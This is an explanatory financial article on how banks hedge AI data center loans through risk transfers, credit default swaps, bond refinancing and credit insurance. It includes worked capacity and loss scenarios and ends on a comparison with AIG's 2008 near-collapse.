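In a significant risk transfer (SRT), the bank keeps the loans. It picks a pool of them and divides the pool's possible losses into slices. Investors, mostly hedge funds, pension funds and private credit funds, agree to cover the first slice, which is typically 5% to 15% of the pool. They often do this by buying notes from the bank or from a company set up for the deal. The cash they pay stays available to cover losses, so the bank doesn't have to trust them to pay later.

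When a borrower defaults, the bank works out its loss and keeps that much of the investors' cash. The investors get back whatever remains when the deal ends. If losses exceed the slice, the bank bears the excess.

Investors in significant risk transfers can earn more than 10% a year, according to *Santander and Goldman Sachs Are Preparing New Significant Risk Transfer Deals* (2026), an article on the hedge fund site HedgeCo.Net. The Spanish bank BBVA was finalizing a deal on about €4 billion of loans to medium-sized companies that would pay investors around 7.25 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, according to 信報財經新聞's *滙控擬藉兩宗SRT對沖546億企業貸款風險*. The bank can earn roughly the benchmark rate on the investors' cash, so the protection costs it about 7.25% of that cash a year.

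On a $2 billion pool with a 10% first-loss slice, investors would put up $200 million and the bank would pay them $14.5 million a year above the benchmark. The number of loans in the pool heavily affects how good a deal this is for either side.

The table compares 2,000 small loans with ten large ones. Each loan has a 1% chance of default in a year, lenders recover 60% after a default, and defaults are independent. The capital figures come from the Basel formulas, with a capital ratio of 13% and two and a half years left on the loans and notes. Without an SRT, each pool would need about $213 million of capital.

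| | 2,000 loans of $1 million | Ten loans of $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | $8 million | $8 million |
| Chance of no defaults in a year | Almost zero | 90% |
| Loss from one default | $0.4 million | $80 million |
| Defaults needed to wipe out the investors | 500 | 3 |
| Risk weight on the slice the bank keeps | 15% | About 29% |
| Capital freed | About $180 million | About $145 million |

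Investors in the first pool can expect to lose about $8 million a year and set their price accordingly. Investors in the second will probably lose nothing in a given year, but a single default would cost them 40% of their money. Because they can't rely on averages, they have to study each project, much as an insurer would. They may also ask for the borrowers' names, which a bank can often withhold when a pool contains thousands of loans.

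It is also unrealistic to assume that data center loans default independently. If three of the ten projects lease to Oracle, trouble at Oracle alone could wipe out the investors, so they would want a higher return. The bank would also get less capital relief, because the Basel formula penalizes pools with few loans. The bank's supervisor must accept that the deal transfers a significant part of the risk.

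A bank can also mix data center loans with other project loans. EconoTimes reported that BBVA was in talks in late November about an SRT on about €2 billion of project finance loans, and that data centers might make up roughly a quarter of them. If every data center loan in that pool defaulted and lenders recovered 60%, the loss would be about €200 million, or 10% of the pool.

Deutsche Bank has considered a risk transfer on another €2 billion of project finance loans, according to Beinsure, which gives no terms or date. It is unclear how many of those loans are for data centers. *德意志銀行擬轉移20億美元基金貸款風險 強化資本管理* (吳, 2026) describes a separate Deutsche Bank SRT on about $2 billion of short-term loans that private equity and credit funds use until their investors send money. Deutsche's chief financial officer, Raja Akram, had told analysts in July that the bank would launch a new SRT platform in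 the second half of the year to free up capital.

JPMorgan and Citigroup also planned to keep their AI loans and pass on part of the risk. Banks often adjust their balance sheets before the end of the year, which may partly explain why these plans became public in November.

HSBC, BBVA, JPMorgan and Citigroup were still planning or discussing their data center SRTs when the press reported them. Banks can close these deals privately, so one may have gone through without being reported. For now, the BBVA deal on company loans is the best guide to pricing, though investors in a data center SRT would probably ask for a higher return.

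Crescent Capital, which invests in SRTs, expects banks to issue a record of about $45 billion in 2026, with especially strong growth in deals that hedge AI-related assets. If that figure counts only the slices that investors buy, and those slices cover 5% to 15% of each pool, the pools total roughly $300 billion to $900 billion of loans.

Data center debt could take up a noticeable share of that market. Banks had agreed to lend about $71 billion to the three Oracle projects and the Hubbard campus in Texas. A 10% first-loss slice of that would be $7.1 billion, or about 16% of Crescent's forecast for the year. 信報財經新聞 reports that investors were already asking for better terms in November because banks were offering so many deals and credit markets had become more volatile. HSBC alone was planning two more SRTs, on about $7 billion of loans to large companies in the US and Asia.

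### Buying a credit default swap

When a company defaults, traders hold an auction of its bonds to set how much CDS sellers must pay. If the bonds sell for 40 cents on the dollar, the sellers pay the other 60. A CDS buyer doesn't need to own any of the company's debt.

For a CDS market to work, dealers must judge the company's credit every day and find others willing to take the opposite side. They can do this for Oracle or Meta, which publish accounts and have many bonds that investors trade. CoreWeave also has enough bonds and enough worried lenders to support a market.

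Most data center project companies have neither public accounts nor traded bonds. They borrow through private loans, and only the lenders see the details. Even a project company that has sold bonds, such as the one behind the Abernathy data center in Texas, may have a single issue that few investors want to trade. A dealer who sold protection on it would struggle to hedge the risk.

A lender can buy CDS protection on the tenant instead. At Oracle's October 20 price of 343 basis points, $100 million of protection cost $3.43 million a year. This might suit a bank that lent to Project Jupiter, because the project company needs Oracle's rent to repay its loan. But the project company could run out of money without Oracle defaulting, for example if Oracle had a legal right to delay its rent and kept paying its own bondholders. The bank would then lose money on the loan and collect nothing on the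 CDS.

The bank could still make a profit on the CDS without a default. The price of Oracle CDS rose by 55 basis points in less than a week in October, which would have added a little over $2 million to the value of $100 million of five-year protection. The bank could have sold the contract and used the profit to offset a fall in the loan's value. An insurance policy doesn't offer this gain, because it pays only after the borrower misses a payment.

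A credit default swap (CDS) on the tenant normally doesn't reduce the capital a bank must hold against a loan to the project company, because the swap covers a different company's debt. It can also make the bank's profits more volatile, because banks usually record changes in a CDS's value immediately but keep a performing loan at roughly its original value. If Oracle's CDS price fell, the bank would report a loss on the swap even if the loan had become safer.

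### Refinancing with bonds

Refinancing repays the banks in full and ends their exposure unless they buy some of the new bonds. However, the borrower decides when to refinance and needs investors to buy the bonds, so a bank can't count on refinancing in a weak market.

A data center owner can sell asset-backed securities (ABS), a type of bond, usually once tenants have started paying rent. The owner transfers the buildings and leases to a separate company, which sells notes to investors. The company uses the rent to pay running costs, then interest and any principal due on the safest notes, then the riskier notes, and finally the owner. If rent falls below an agreed level, the owner typically has to wait while noteholders receive the surplus.

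Annual sales of data center asset-backed securities (ABS) grew from $2.4 billion in 2020 to $15.5 billion in 2025 and were on course for another record in 2026, according to Almazora. Data center owners can also take out a mortgage and have a bank turn it into commercial mortgage-backed securities, which are a larger market for data centers than ABS.

US rules written after the 2008 financial crisis usually require the sponsor of an ABS deal to keep at least 5% of the risk. In July 2026 the law firm Latham & Watkins asked the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) whether this requirement applied to data center deals. The staff replied on July 29 that the deals Latham described fell outside it.

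Stan (2026) explains the reasoning in *Data centre securitisation*. The legal definition of an ABS refers to a "self-liquidating" financial asset, which turns into cash within a limited time. A data center doesn't do this because the issuer of the notes still owns the building after repaying investors, whereas a mortgage ends when the borrower repays it. The SEC staff's answer therefore left deals backed by mortgage loans under the old rules.

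Kevin Fingeret, a partner at Latham, said the rules had forced sponsors into ownership structures that didn't suit their aims. Without those rules, an owner can keep less of its own money in a project and may find refinancing more attractive. This helps banks only if investors still want the notes, and some may trust a deal less if its sponsor has less money at stake. The SEC staff also wrote that the letter has no legal force, so sponsors can't be certain a court would agree with it.

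The letter probably does little to help banks that lent to unfinished projects. ABS investors generally want projects that already collect rent, but the banks are most exposed just before completion. The argument that a data center outlasts its debt is also less convincing for AI chips, which lose value much faster than buildings and land.

In August, Almazora cited a Morgan Stanley note that found the extra yield on data center ABS was still close to its low for the year, even though investors were demanding more from hyperscalers. By late October, the highest-rated data center bonds yielded almost 7%. An owner with a cheaper bank loan would then have had good reason to delay refinancing, leaving its banks with the risk for longer.

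### When a bank would prefer insurance

| Method | Cost to the bank | Capital relief | Dependence on the provider's promise | Who finds out | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk insurance | Yearly premium | Partial; depends on the insurer's risk weight | High | Insurers and brokers; often not the borrower | Each insurer must first assess the loan |
| SRT | Yearly payments to investors | Often large, but less for a pool of few loans | Low, because investors pay cash upfront | Investors, who may not learn every borrower's name | Often months |
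| Loan sale | Any discount, booked immediately | Full, minus the loss on the sale | None after a full transfer | Bidders and often the borrower | Weeks for an auction, longer if buyers are scarce |
| CDS on the tenant | Yearly fee | Normally none on a project loan | Low, because the two sides usually post collateral as prices move | The dealer, but not the borrower | Can be the same day |
| Bonds or ABS | Mostly falls on the borrower | Full once the borrower repays the loan | None | Bond investors and rating agencies | Months; the borrower decides when |

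If the bank with ten loans of $200 million insured half of each one at a premium of 1%, it would pay $10 million a year, compared with $14.5 million for the SRT. Insurance would free about $19 million to $81 million of capital, using the insurer risk weights from the earlier capital example without the lower LGD that the UK is phasing out. The SRT would free about $145 million. Both prices are rough assumptions, and an SRT on data centers would probably cost more than BBVA's. An SRT would still be a strong option for a bank that mainly wants capital relief.

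Insurance offers better protection than an SRT if many loans default. If one of the ten loans defaults and costs $80 million, SRT investors cover all of it and insurers cover half. If five default, each method covers $200 million of the $400 million loss. Beyond that, SRT investors pay nothing more, while insurers keep paying half. A bank worried that many AI borrowers could fail together might therefore prefer insurance, provided the insurers could survive such a crisis.

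Insurance also works for a single loan, so a bank can reduce its exposure to Oracle without assembling a pool. This fits Barclays' reported request for heavy cover on only some of its loans. An insured bank also keeps its relationship with the borrower and avoids booking a loss on a loan it expects to be repaid.

A bank that has lost confidence in a project would do better to sell its loan than to insure it. Insurers would charge more or refuse once the bank explained its concerns, and the bank would still hold the uninsured part. A lender that sold its share of the Project Jupiter debt, even at 85 cents on the dollar, would no longer have to follow the permit dispute or lend more money as construction continued.

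## How much data center credit can insurers take on?

Insurers could probably cover half of a $1 billion data center loan, though it might take about 30 of them. Covering half of a $10 billion portfolio would be much harder, because by May 2026 several insurers were at or near their overall limits for data centers.

### Who sells the cover

Data center loans fall under non-trade credit insurance. Sellers include specialist teams inside large insurers such as AIG, Chubb and Liberty, and syndicates at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where managing firms write policies using investors' capital. Banks can also buy from managing general agents (MGAs), which assess loans and sign policies on behalf of insurers, which pay the claims.

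Most of these sellers pass on some of their risk to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies. In a common arrangement, the reinsurer takes a fixed share of every policy's premiums and losses. Reinsurers therefore influence what insurers can offer. Munich Re, Swiss Re and SCOR, which are best known as reinsurers, also sell credit insurance directly.

The insurance broker Willis Towers Watson (WTW) lists the main sellers in its *Credit and Political Risk Insurance Capacity Survey and Market Update* (2025). WTW counted 75 insurers, up from 67 a year earlier. Just over 50 of them offered non-trade cover. AXA XL, Beazley and Coface were among those that did not.

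The list makes the market look more spread out than it is. Tierra, a managing general agent (MGA), writes policies for Ascot, Everest and a third insurer, and Pernix, another MGA, writes them for Fidelis. Ascot, Everest and Fidelis also have their own entries. If Everest caps its total data center exposure, it would presumably count the policies Tierra writes for it.

### How much they will cover on one loan

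WTW asked each insurer for the most it would cover on a single deal. For non-trade loans, the answers added up to $2.5 billion in early 2025, 7.5% more than a year earlier. WTW also used its own deals and insurers' comments to estimate how much each insurer typically covers. Those estimates added up to only $912 million, or about $17 million per insurer.

The typical amounts are the better guide to what a bank could buy. Stuart Ashworth, WTW's head of broking, wrote that insurers very rarely use their full theoretical capacity. He recalled a time when a broker could get more than $250 million of cover from two insurers in a morning. Banks now often prefer to spread a loan among many insurers, partly to avoid depending on any one of them.

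A larger figure, more than $4 billion, comes from Gallagher's *Structured Credit and Political Risk Insurance Market Update* (2026), a report by another broker. This is also an amount per deal and not a total for the market. More importantly, it applies to debts owed by governments and companies they control. Capacity for private borrowers was "not far behind", according to Gallagher, but the broker tracks non-trade loans separately because many insurers treat them differently. In January 2022, non-trade had the least capacity of Gallagher's four categories, at about $2 billion, as Commercial Risk's *Structured credit and political risk insurance capacity grows, says Gallagher* (2022) reported. WTW's $2.5 billion is therefore closer to the maximum for a data center loan. (Some much larger figures for data center insurance refer to property cover.)

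The length of cover is unlikely to be a problem. Most insurers on WTW's list would cover a non-trade loan for five to ten years, and some would cover project finance for longer. Munich Re's Lloyd's syndicate, for example, could offer up to 15 years. A construction loan usually needs much shorter cover.

The nuclear exclusion, which can prevent capital relief, could matter more. Insurers need their reinsurers' approval to remove it. All 41 insurers that answered WTW's question could offer some cover without the exclusion, but only five could offer it with no restriction or in significant amounts. A bank that insists on removing the exclusion may therefore find far less than $912 million available.

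### Half of a $1 billion loan

A bank could easily hold $1 billion of a single data center loan. About 20 banks lent $18 billion to Project Jupiter, an average of $900 million each.

The table shows how many insurers a bank would need to cover half of a $1 billion loan, and then half of ten such loans to different borrowers. It assumes the insurers on each loan take roughly equal shares and none has reached a limit for the sector.

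| Most that each insurer takes per loan | Insurers needed for one loan | Each insurer's total if the same group covers all ten loans | Insurers needed if each covers only one of the ten loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10 | $500 million | 100 |
| $30 million | 17 | About $290 million | 170 |
| $17 million (2025 average) | 30 | About $170 million | 300 |

The first two rows are optimistic, because only about ten of the insurers on WTW's list typically took $30 million or more of a non-trade loan. Two of those, Dhaman and Etihad Credit Insurance, are Gulf institutions that exist mainly to support their own region's trade and investment, so they are unlikely to insure a data center in Texas.

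$500 million of cover would use more than half of what the whole market usually offers on one deal. A broker might still arrange it by persuading some insurers to take more than usual. But this calculation includes only one bank, and other lenders to the same project may want insurance too. If all 20 of Project Jupiter's original lenders had tried to insure half of their loans, they would have needed $9 billion of cover on one borrower, more than three times the market's theoretical maximum of $2.5 billion.

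Smaller loans are easier to place individually. If Barclays' $10 billion consisted of 50 loans of $200 million, covering half of each would take only two to four insurers per loan at $30 million to $50 million each. However, the insurers would still hold $5 billion of data center risk between them, and sector limits restrict that total.

### How an insurer sets a sector limit

Insurers rarely publish their sector limits or explain how they set them. One simple method starts with the largest loss an insurer is willing to take from one industry in a very bad year. The insurer then estimates what share of its insured loans would default that year and how much of each defaulted loan it would lose after recoveries.

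Suppose an insurer is willing to lose $60 million on data centers. It expects 30% of the loans to default in a very bad year and lenders to recover 60% of what they are owed on those loans. It would then lose 12% of the amount it covers (30% × 40%), so its limit is $500 million ($60 million / 12%). If it expects half of the loans to default, the limit falls to $300 million. If all the loans depend on one tenant and could default together, the limit is $150 million.

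This is why an insurer, like a bank, has to add together loans that depend on the same tenant. An insurer that covered $40 million on each of the Oracle projects Jupiter, Lighthouse and Frontier would have $120 million of exposure to Oracle. If its limit for Oracle were $100 million, it could cover only $20 million of the third loan, even if it had room left for data centers in general. The Hubbard loan would count toward an insurer's limits for both Anthropic and Google.

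The insurer also has to add up the policies it has sold to different banks. Barclays and HSBC may therefore have been competing for the same capacity, along with any other bank that wanted cover on the same tenants.

Limits on exposure to individual countries can restrict capacity further. US borrowers already made up 39% of the credit that WTW had placed with insurers by early 2025, and many of the largest data center projects are in the United States.

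Once an insurer reaches its exposure limit, it usually has to wait for borrowers to repay before it can sell more cover. A bridge loan might be repaid within a year if the borrower can refinance it. When bond investors are reluctant to buy, as they were in October 2026, loans stay outstanding for longer, so insurers have less cover to sell at a time when banks want more of it.

### How close to full were they?

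WTW surveyed the market again in May 2026. According to Duarte and Shaw, credit insurers had increased their exposure to data centers, but several providers of non-trade cover said they were "approaching sector limits or are already full on data center exposure".

"Several" could mean five insurers or 25, and it matters which ones. Losing AIG or Liberty, which each typically took about $30 million of a loan, would hurt a bank more than losing a syndicate that took $5 million. An insurer approaching its limit can still sell some cover.

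The similar warning that Duarte and Baigorri reported in late October may come from the same survey rather than new evidence. If no insurer had raised its limit since May, insurers probably had even less room by then, because banks had kept lending and some had presumably bought cover.

The next table estimates whether insurers could still take on $5 billion, half of Barclays' reported $10 billion. It assumes that 50 insurers each have the same limit for data centers and have already used 80% of it. The limits and the 80% are invented because the real figures are private.

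| Limit per insurer | Total for 50 insurers | Room left |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| $250 million | $12.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| $500 million | $25 billion | $5 billion |

Only the highest limit leaves enough room, and Barclays would need all of it. The bank could get cover more easily if it wanted heavy cover on only a few loans, as Bloomberg's source suggested, or if insurers had used less of their limits. But the table may overstate the available room, because it ignores limits on individual tenants and counts some insurers twice through their MGAs.

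Even $25 billion would be small compared with the debt that banks hold. Half of the $71 billion committed to just the three Oracle projects and the Hubbard campus is more than $35 billion.

### Plenty of capacity elsewhere

In early 2026, most evidence suggested that the credit insurance market as a whole was growing and competitive. When the broker Gallagher began collecting figures in 2010, 31 insurers could together cover just under $750 million of a deal with a private borrower. By September 2025, more than 75 could cover about $3 billion, according to Gallagher's *Structured Credit and Political Risk Insurance Market Update* (2025). In March 2026, Gallagher reported that insurers were often charging a much smaller share of a bank's interest margin than in the past.

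Phil Bonner of the reinsurance broker Howden Re said in an outlook for January 2026 that new capacity had largely matched strong demand from banks and companies. ICISA (2026) surveyed its members in January and February and found that prices were falling. Members that sell credit and political risk insurance were the most optimistic about growth in demand.

Cover for data centers can still be scarce. An insurer can have spare capital, compete hard to insure a bank's loans to food companies or wind farms, and still refuse to insure another loan that depends on Oracle. Another $5 billion of cover would add only about 1% to the credit insurance that the banks in IACPM's survey already had, but all of it would be in one industry, and much of it would probably depend on a handful of tenants.

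Competition may have helped use up insurers' sector limits. Gallagher said in 2025 that insurers were moving into new types of lending to increase their premium income. Data center loans were large and the tenants were well known, and by January 2025 data centers were already among the ten biggest industries in WTW's exposure figures.

Most of these optimistic reports also came out before WTW's May survey and well before the autumn selloff in AI debt, so they are a poor guide to what insurers would have charged Barclays in late October. A bank could probably still get a good price for insuring an ordinary corporate loan, but for a loan to a half-built data center it might have had to accept whatever the remaining insurers offered.

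### What could add capacity

Reinsurance is the quickest way for an existing insurer to cover more loans. The insurer that is willing to lose $60 million and has a limit of $500 million could cover $1 billion of loans if reinsurers agreed to bear half of every loss. It would still lose no more than $60 million in its bad year.

Reinsurers' capital reached a record $648 billion at the end of 2025, according to ProgramBusiness' *Reinsurance Capital Hits Record $648 Billion in 2025, Gallagher Re Reports* (2026). That capital has to support every kind of insurance, including hurricanes and car accidents, so only a small part of it is available for credit. A reinsurer that works with 20 credit insurers may also find the same data centers in all 20 portfolios and reach its own limit. ICISA's survey found that reinsurers were more worried than other members about future claims and insolvencies.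 Many reinsurance contracts renew on 1 January, when reinsurers could restrict data center cover for 2027.

New sellers could also add capacity. The insurers on WTW's list that don't offer non-trade cover could start, and investors could back new MGAs. A new insurer has no data center loans on its books, so its whole limit is available. But it has to hire people who can judge construction schedules, power contracts and leases, and it needs a good credit rating. WTW ranks an insurer's rating as the most important consideration for banks, ahead of the length, price and amount of cover.

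Higher premiums would encourage insurers to raise their limits, but perhaps not by much. An insurer that charges 1% a year on $500 million of cover collects $5 million, so it needs 12 years of premiums to pay for a $60 million loss. Doubling the premium cuts that to six years but doesn't make the loss any smaller. There is also a limit to what banks will pay. In the earlier example, a premium above 1.25% reduced the bank's return on capital. A bank constrained by a lending limit might pay more than that, but one that mainly wants capital relief probably wouldn't.

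Existing insurers were also becoming more cautious about credit in general. *Global CPRI Claims Review 2025* (Simpson, 2026) forecast that claims would rise over the next one to two years as credit conditions tightened, and that insurers would examine new deals more closely. WTW's bank clients claimed only $30.7 million in 2024, mostly for instalments on older government defaults. A single $500 million claim on a data center loan would be about 16 times as large.

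Normal growth in insurers' capacity is unlikely to close the gap. Their maximum capacity for a non-trade deal grew by 7.5% in the year to February 2025, while the five big US cloud companies planned to raise their capital spending by nearly 50% between 2026 and 2027. Unless insurers are willing to commit much more of their capital to this sector, the share of its debt they can cover will shrink.

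## Who bears the losses if data center borrowers default?

When a data center project fails, the developer loses its own money first, and any lender ranking below the banks loses next. At Hubbard, Eagle Point and other investors lent about $1.3 billion that ranks below the banks' loans. The banks bear the remaining loss, which credit insurance would split between them and the insurers.

### How a loan could fail

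Project finance loans have a good record. Moody's, a credit rating agency that has tracked them since the 1980s, has found that roughly 6% default within ten years and that lenders eventually recover about 80% of a defaulted loan on average. Most of those loans paid for power stations, roads, pipelines and similar projects, which often sell something essential under very long contracts. Large AI campuses are too new to have a comparable record.

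Delay is the most immediate danger for a construction lender. The developer normally borrows enough to pay interest until the planned completion date, plus a reserve. A $1 billion loan at 8% costs $80 million a year in interest, so a $40 million reserve covers a delay of six months. After that, the project company misses a payment unless someone puts in more money. By then the tenant may also have the right to cancel its lease.

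Moody's drew attention to construction setbacks at data centers in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (2026). The best-documented case is Project Jupiter, which has had a permit dispute and a warning from Oracle about rent. Jupiter's debt was priced at about 85 cents on the dollar in November, close to the 80-cent level below which traders often call a loan distressed.

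A data center borrower can default even after the building is finished if its tenant can't pay rent. 董 reports that CoreWeave had about $52 billion of debt and lease obligations at the end of June. It had also sold nearly all of its computing capacity for 2027, so it had no immediate shortage of customers. But CoreWeave wants to borrow more against contracts with AI labs that have weaker credit ratings. If one of those labs stopped paying CoreWeave, CoreWeave might stop paying rent, and the project company it rents from could default despite having no contract with the lab.

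The investment firms Ares, Blue Owl and Blackstone point to their long leases when discussing the risk of data center lending. A lease protects lenders fully only if it lasts as long as the debt. Suppose a project company borrows $1 billion at 7% interest, repayable in equal yearly installments over 20 years, and its tenant has a 15-year lease. When the lease ends, the company still owes about $387 million and needs rent from a new tenant to repay it. A bank that lends for construction expects to be repaid long before then, but bond investors who foresee the gap may refuse to refinance the bank's loan.

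Chips lose value quickly, which matters most to lenders to neoclouds because chips often secure their loans. CoreWeave obtained an investment-grade rating on an $8.5 billion loan secured on computing equipment and a contract with Meta. The rating presumably depends more on Meta's promise to pay than on the equipment's resale value. When the customer is less creditworthy, lenders rely more on what the chips would sell for. If the customer leaves after three years and the borrower defaults with $400 million outstanding, selling chips that cost $1 billion for $300 million would leave lenders with a $100 million loss.

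Finally, a project with a sound building and a solvent tenant can default because nobody will refinance its loan. Refinancing is quick when investors are keen. Panelists at a New York conference described bonds backed by one building and one tenant selling within 24 to 48 hours, according to Octus reporter Taubman. But in October 2026, similar borrowers were paying double-digit yields. Moody's singled out loans due between 2027 and 2029, when many borrowers may need to refinance at about the same time. If a borrower can't refinance, lenders usually prefer to extend the loan, because seizing a good building would gain them little.

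### Two scenarios for $10 billion of loans

Suppose a bank has lent $10 billion to data center projects and insured half of each loan. In the mild scenario, 10% of the loans default and lenders lose 40% of what those borrowers owe. In the severe scenario, 40% default and lenders lose 60%. The table adds Moody's long-run averages for comparison and leaves out premiums, interest and legal costs.

| $ million | Long-run average | Mild scenario | Severe scenario |
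|---|---|---|---|
| Loans that default | 600 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Total loss after recoveries | 120 | 400 | 2,400 |
| Claims that insurers pay first | 300 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Insurers' share of recoveries | 240 | 300 | 800 |
| **Insurers' final loss** | **60** | **200** | **1,200** |
| **Bank's final loss** | **60** | **200** | **1,200** |

At a premium of 1% a year for three years, the bank would pay $150 million for this cover. In the mild scenario, the policy would lower the bank's total cost only from $400 million to $350 million. In the severe scenario, it would save the bank just over $1 billion. If losses matched the long-run average, the bank would pay more in premiums than it got back. The policy therefore mainly protects the bank in a disaster, when the insurers are also under the most strain.

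If 30 insurers shared the cover equally, each would pay claims of about $67 million in the severe scenario and lose $40 million after recoveries. A large insurance group could easily absorb that loss, but it would be at greater risk if it had also insured other banks' data center loans. In the severe scenario, insurers lose 24% of the amount they cover, twice the 12% in the earlier example of how an insurer might set its limit. An insurer with $500 million of cover across several banks would lose $120 million, when it had planned to lose no more than $60 million.

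If insurers providing a quarter of the cover also failed in the severe scenario and paid nothing, the bank's loss would rise from $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion, even after it kept their share of the recoveries.

### Why shared tenants make the severe scenario likelier

If ten $1 billion loans each have a 10% chance of defaulting before repayment, one defaults on average, as in the mild scenario. If the defaults are independent, the chance of at least four is about 1.3%, or 1 in 78.

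Now suppose that four of the ten projects lease to the same company and default only if that company fails. Each loan still has a 10% chance of default, and the average number of defaults is still one. But the chance of at least four defaults rises to about 10%, because that company's failure alone would cause four. Assessing the loans one by one would not reveal this difference between the two portfolios.

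Real portfolios fall in between, since a project can fail alone and a tenant in trouble may keep paying for its best sites. But tenants are also connected. OpenAI is a major customer of both Oracle and CoreWeave, so loans that depend on either company may become riskier if OpenAI cuts its spending.

Neighboring campuses can also fail together for physical reasons. In an August analysis, the insurance broker Aon warned that campuses in the same region may share power and other systems, according to EconoTimes' *Aon CEO Greg Case Says Data Center Clusters Could Limit Debt Access* (2026). A fault at one substation could therefore delay several projects at once, even if they have different tenants.

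Connected defaults also tend to increase the loss on each default. A lender that seizes one half-built data center might sell it to a hyperscaler for a good price. If four come up for sale together, just after a big tenant has failed, buyers can wait for lower prices. It therefore makes sense for the severe scenario to combine more defaults with lower recoveries.

### Insurers own this debt as well

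Insurers also bear losses as investors in data center debt, and they probably hold much more of it than they insure for banks.

Life insurers collect money now and pay it out decades later, so they buy bonds and loans that provide income in the meantime. Many have moved from public bonds into private placements, which a borrower sells directly to a few investors. S&P Global (2026) reports that private credit can pay 2 percentage points more than a similarly rated public bond. It puts private placements at 23.4% of US life insurers' bonds in 2025, up from 18.3% in 2021. Rosanes (2026), in *Private credit now dominates life insurer bonds as NAIC rewrites the rulebook*, gives a share of nearly half. The two figures probably differ because some counts include fairly freely traded bonds that companies sell to large investors without a public offering.

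Barclays analysts estimate that private credit made up about 10% of US life insurers' total assets at the end of 2025, and that the share could exceed 15% at insurers with ties to private equity firms, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Sector's Private Credit Ties Has Investors Concerned* (2026). These figures cover all private credit, not just loans to data centers.

By a rough calculation, insurers could lose more on their investments in data center debt than on credit insurance policies. US insurers hold $1.2 trillion of private credit, according to *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026). If 5% of that were data center debt, an invented share, they would hold $60 billion of it and lose $14.4 billion at the severe scenario's 24% loss rate. That is 12 times what credit insurers would lose on the $10 billion portfolio.

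CoreWeave wants insurers to own more data center debt. 董 reports that its co-founder Brannin McBee described the money available from insurers as unlimited and hopes to win investment-grade ratings for the company and more of its chip-backed debt. Insurers prefer investment-grade debt because regulators require them to hold less capital against it.

An insurer may not notice how exposed it is to one company. *Insurance Themes* (2026), a paper from the investment manager Voya, gives the example of an insurer that owns Meta's shares and bonds, a private placement for a Meta data center and debt secured on Meta's chips. A different investment team could hold each one, with nobody adding up the total.

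### Are the ratings right?

Some data center projects have investment-grade ratings before construction is finished. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates US state insurance regulators, is reviewing whether those ratings are justified. Lucas (2026) reports in *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure*, citing the *Financial Times*, that the review covers tenants' credit, the clauses that let tenants leave, and builders' records of delays and cost overruns.

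Most of these ratings are private, so outside investors can't check the reasoning. Since January 2026, the NAIC has been able to challenge and override a rating that differs from its own analysis by more than three notches, or steps on the rating scale. It could act if it thought a project rated A- deserved only BB+, which is four notches lower. But if a project rated BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, deserved BB, the NAIC could not use this power because the difference is only two notches. Many disputes about half-built data centers may involve differences that small.

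### Do the same groups sell credit cover?

Most large US life insurers are separate from the companies that sell credit insurance to banks. AIG, a significant seller of this insurance, listed its US life and retirement business as a separate company, Corebridge, in 2022. The private equity-backed life insurers that have bought the most private credit, such as Athene, are mainly investors and are not known for selling policies to banks.

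One exception is the Japanese group Tokio Marine, which sells credit insurance through one subsidiary and owns a US life insurer through another. A group with that structure has to check whether it has both insured and invested in the same project.

Property insurance creates a more common overlap. The insurance rating agency AM Best (2026) points out that insurers that cover the buildings may also have lent money to finance them. A fire at a large campus could then produce a property claim and reduce the value of the insurer's investment. If delays from the fire led the borrower to default, a group that had also sold credit insurance on the debt would face a third loss. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2026), the NAIC's review centers on whether insurers fully understand the credit risk they take as both underwriters and investors.

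### The case that insurance makes banks safer

In the severe scenario without insurance, a single bank loses $2.4 billion. With insurance, the bank loses $1.2 billion and dozens of insurers share the other $1.2 billion. Many of those insurers pass part of their losses on to reinsurers. Reinsurers' total capital is more than 500 times the insurers' combined loss, although most of it supports other kinds of cover.

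Insurers can also wait longer than banks to recover their money. Depositors who lose confidence in a bank can withdraw their savings in a day, but an insurer's customers generally can't demand cash until they suffer an insured loss. Credit insurers have months before they must pay a claim, and they can hold a share of a troubled data center until a buyer appears.

Another benefit of insurance is that someone outside the bank examines the loan. A bank that earns fees for arranging a deal may be too optimistic about it. If 30 insurers assess the same project and most refuse to cover it, the bank learns that the loan may be riskier than it thought.

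### The case that insurance hides and concentrates losses

Capital relief weakens the argument that insurance makes banks safer. Duarte and Shaw note that banks can use the freed capital to compete for more business. With risk weights of 100% for the borrowers and 50% for the insurers, and a capital ratio of 13%, insuring half of the $10 billion portfolio frees $325 million, enough to support another $2.5 billion of lending. The table shows the severe scenario if the bank lends that $2.5 billion to more data centers without insuring the new loans.

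| $ million | No insurance | Half insured | Half insured, freed capital lent again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 10,000 | 10,000 | 12,500 |
| Bank's loss | 2,400 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| Insurers' loss | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| **Total loss** | **2,400** | **2,400** | **3,000** |
| Capital the bank held against the loans | 1,300 | 975 | 1,300 |

The bank is still better off than with no insurance, but half the improvement is gone, and the financial system as a whole loses $600 million more. This is plausible because Barclays' reported aim was to make room for more lending. The result is milder if the bank lends the money to a different industry or insures the new loans too.

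Risk from many banks may also end up with the same few insurers. If twenty banks each insure a different Oracle project with the same insurers, each bank reduces its own exposure to Oracle, but the insurers take on a large exposure to it and all twenty banks depend on them. Confidentiality clauses make this concentration harder to notice, because a bank generally can't find out what cover its rivals have bought.

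Insurers' limits on their exposure to individual sectors and tenants are the main protection against this kind of buildup. By May 2026, several insurers were near their limits or had reached them. That makes it harder for Barclays to get cover, but it also limits the risk to others who depend on those insurers. The protection weakens if insurers raise their limits in response to competition or higher premiums just as the risk grows.

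### Would it be another AIG?

In 2008, the insurance group AIG nearly collapsed after selling credit default swaps on almost $80 billion of investments built largely from mortgages. The swaps required it to hand over cash as collateral when the investments lost market value or when rating agencies downgraded AIG. AIG ran out of cash before most of the investments had defaulted. The Federal Reserve agreed to lend it $85 billion that September, and the US government's total commitments later reached about $182 billion.

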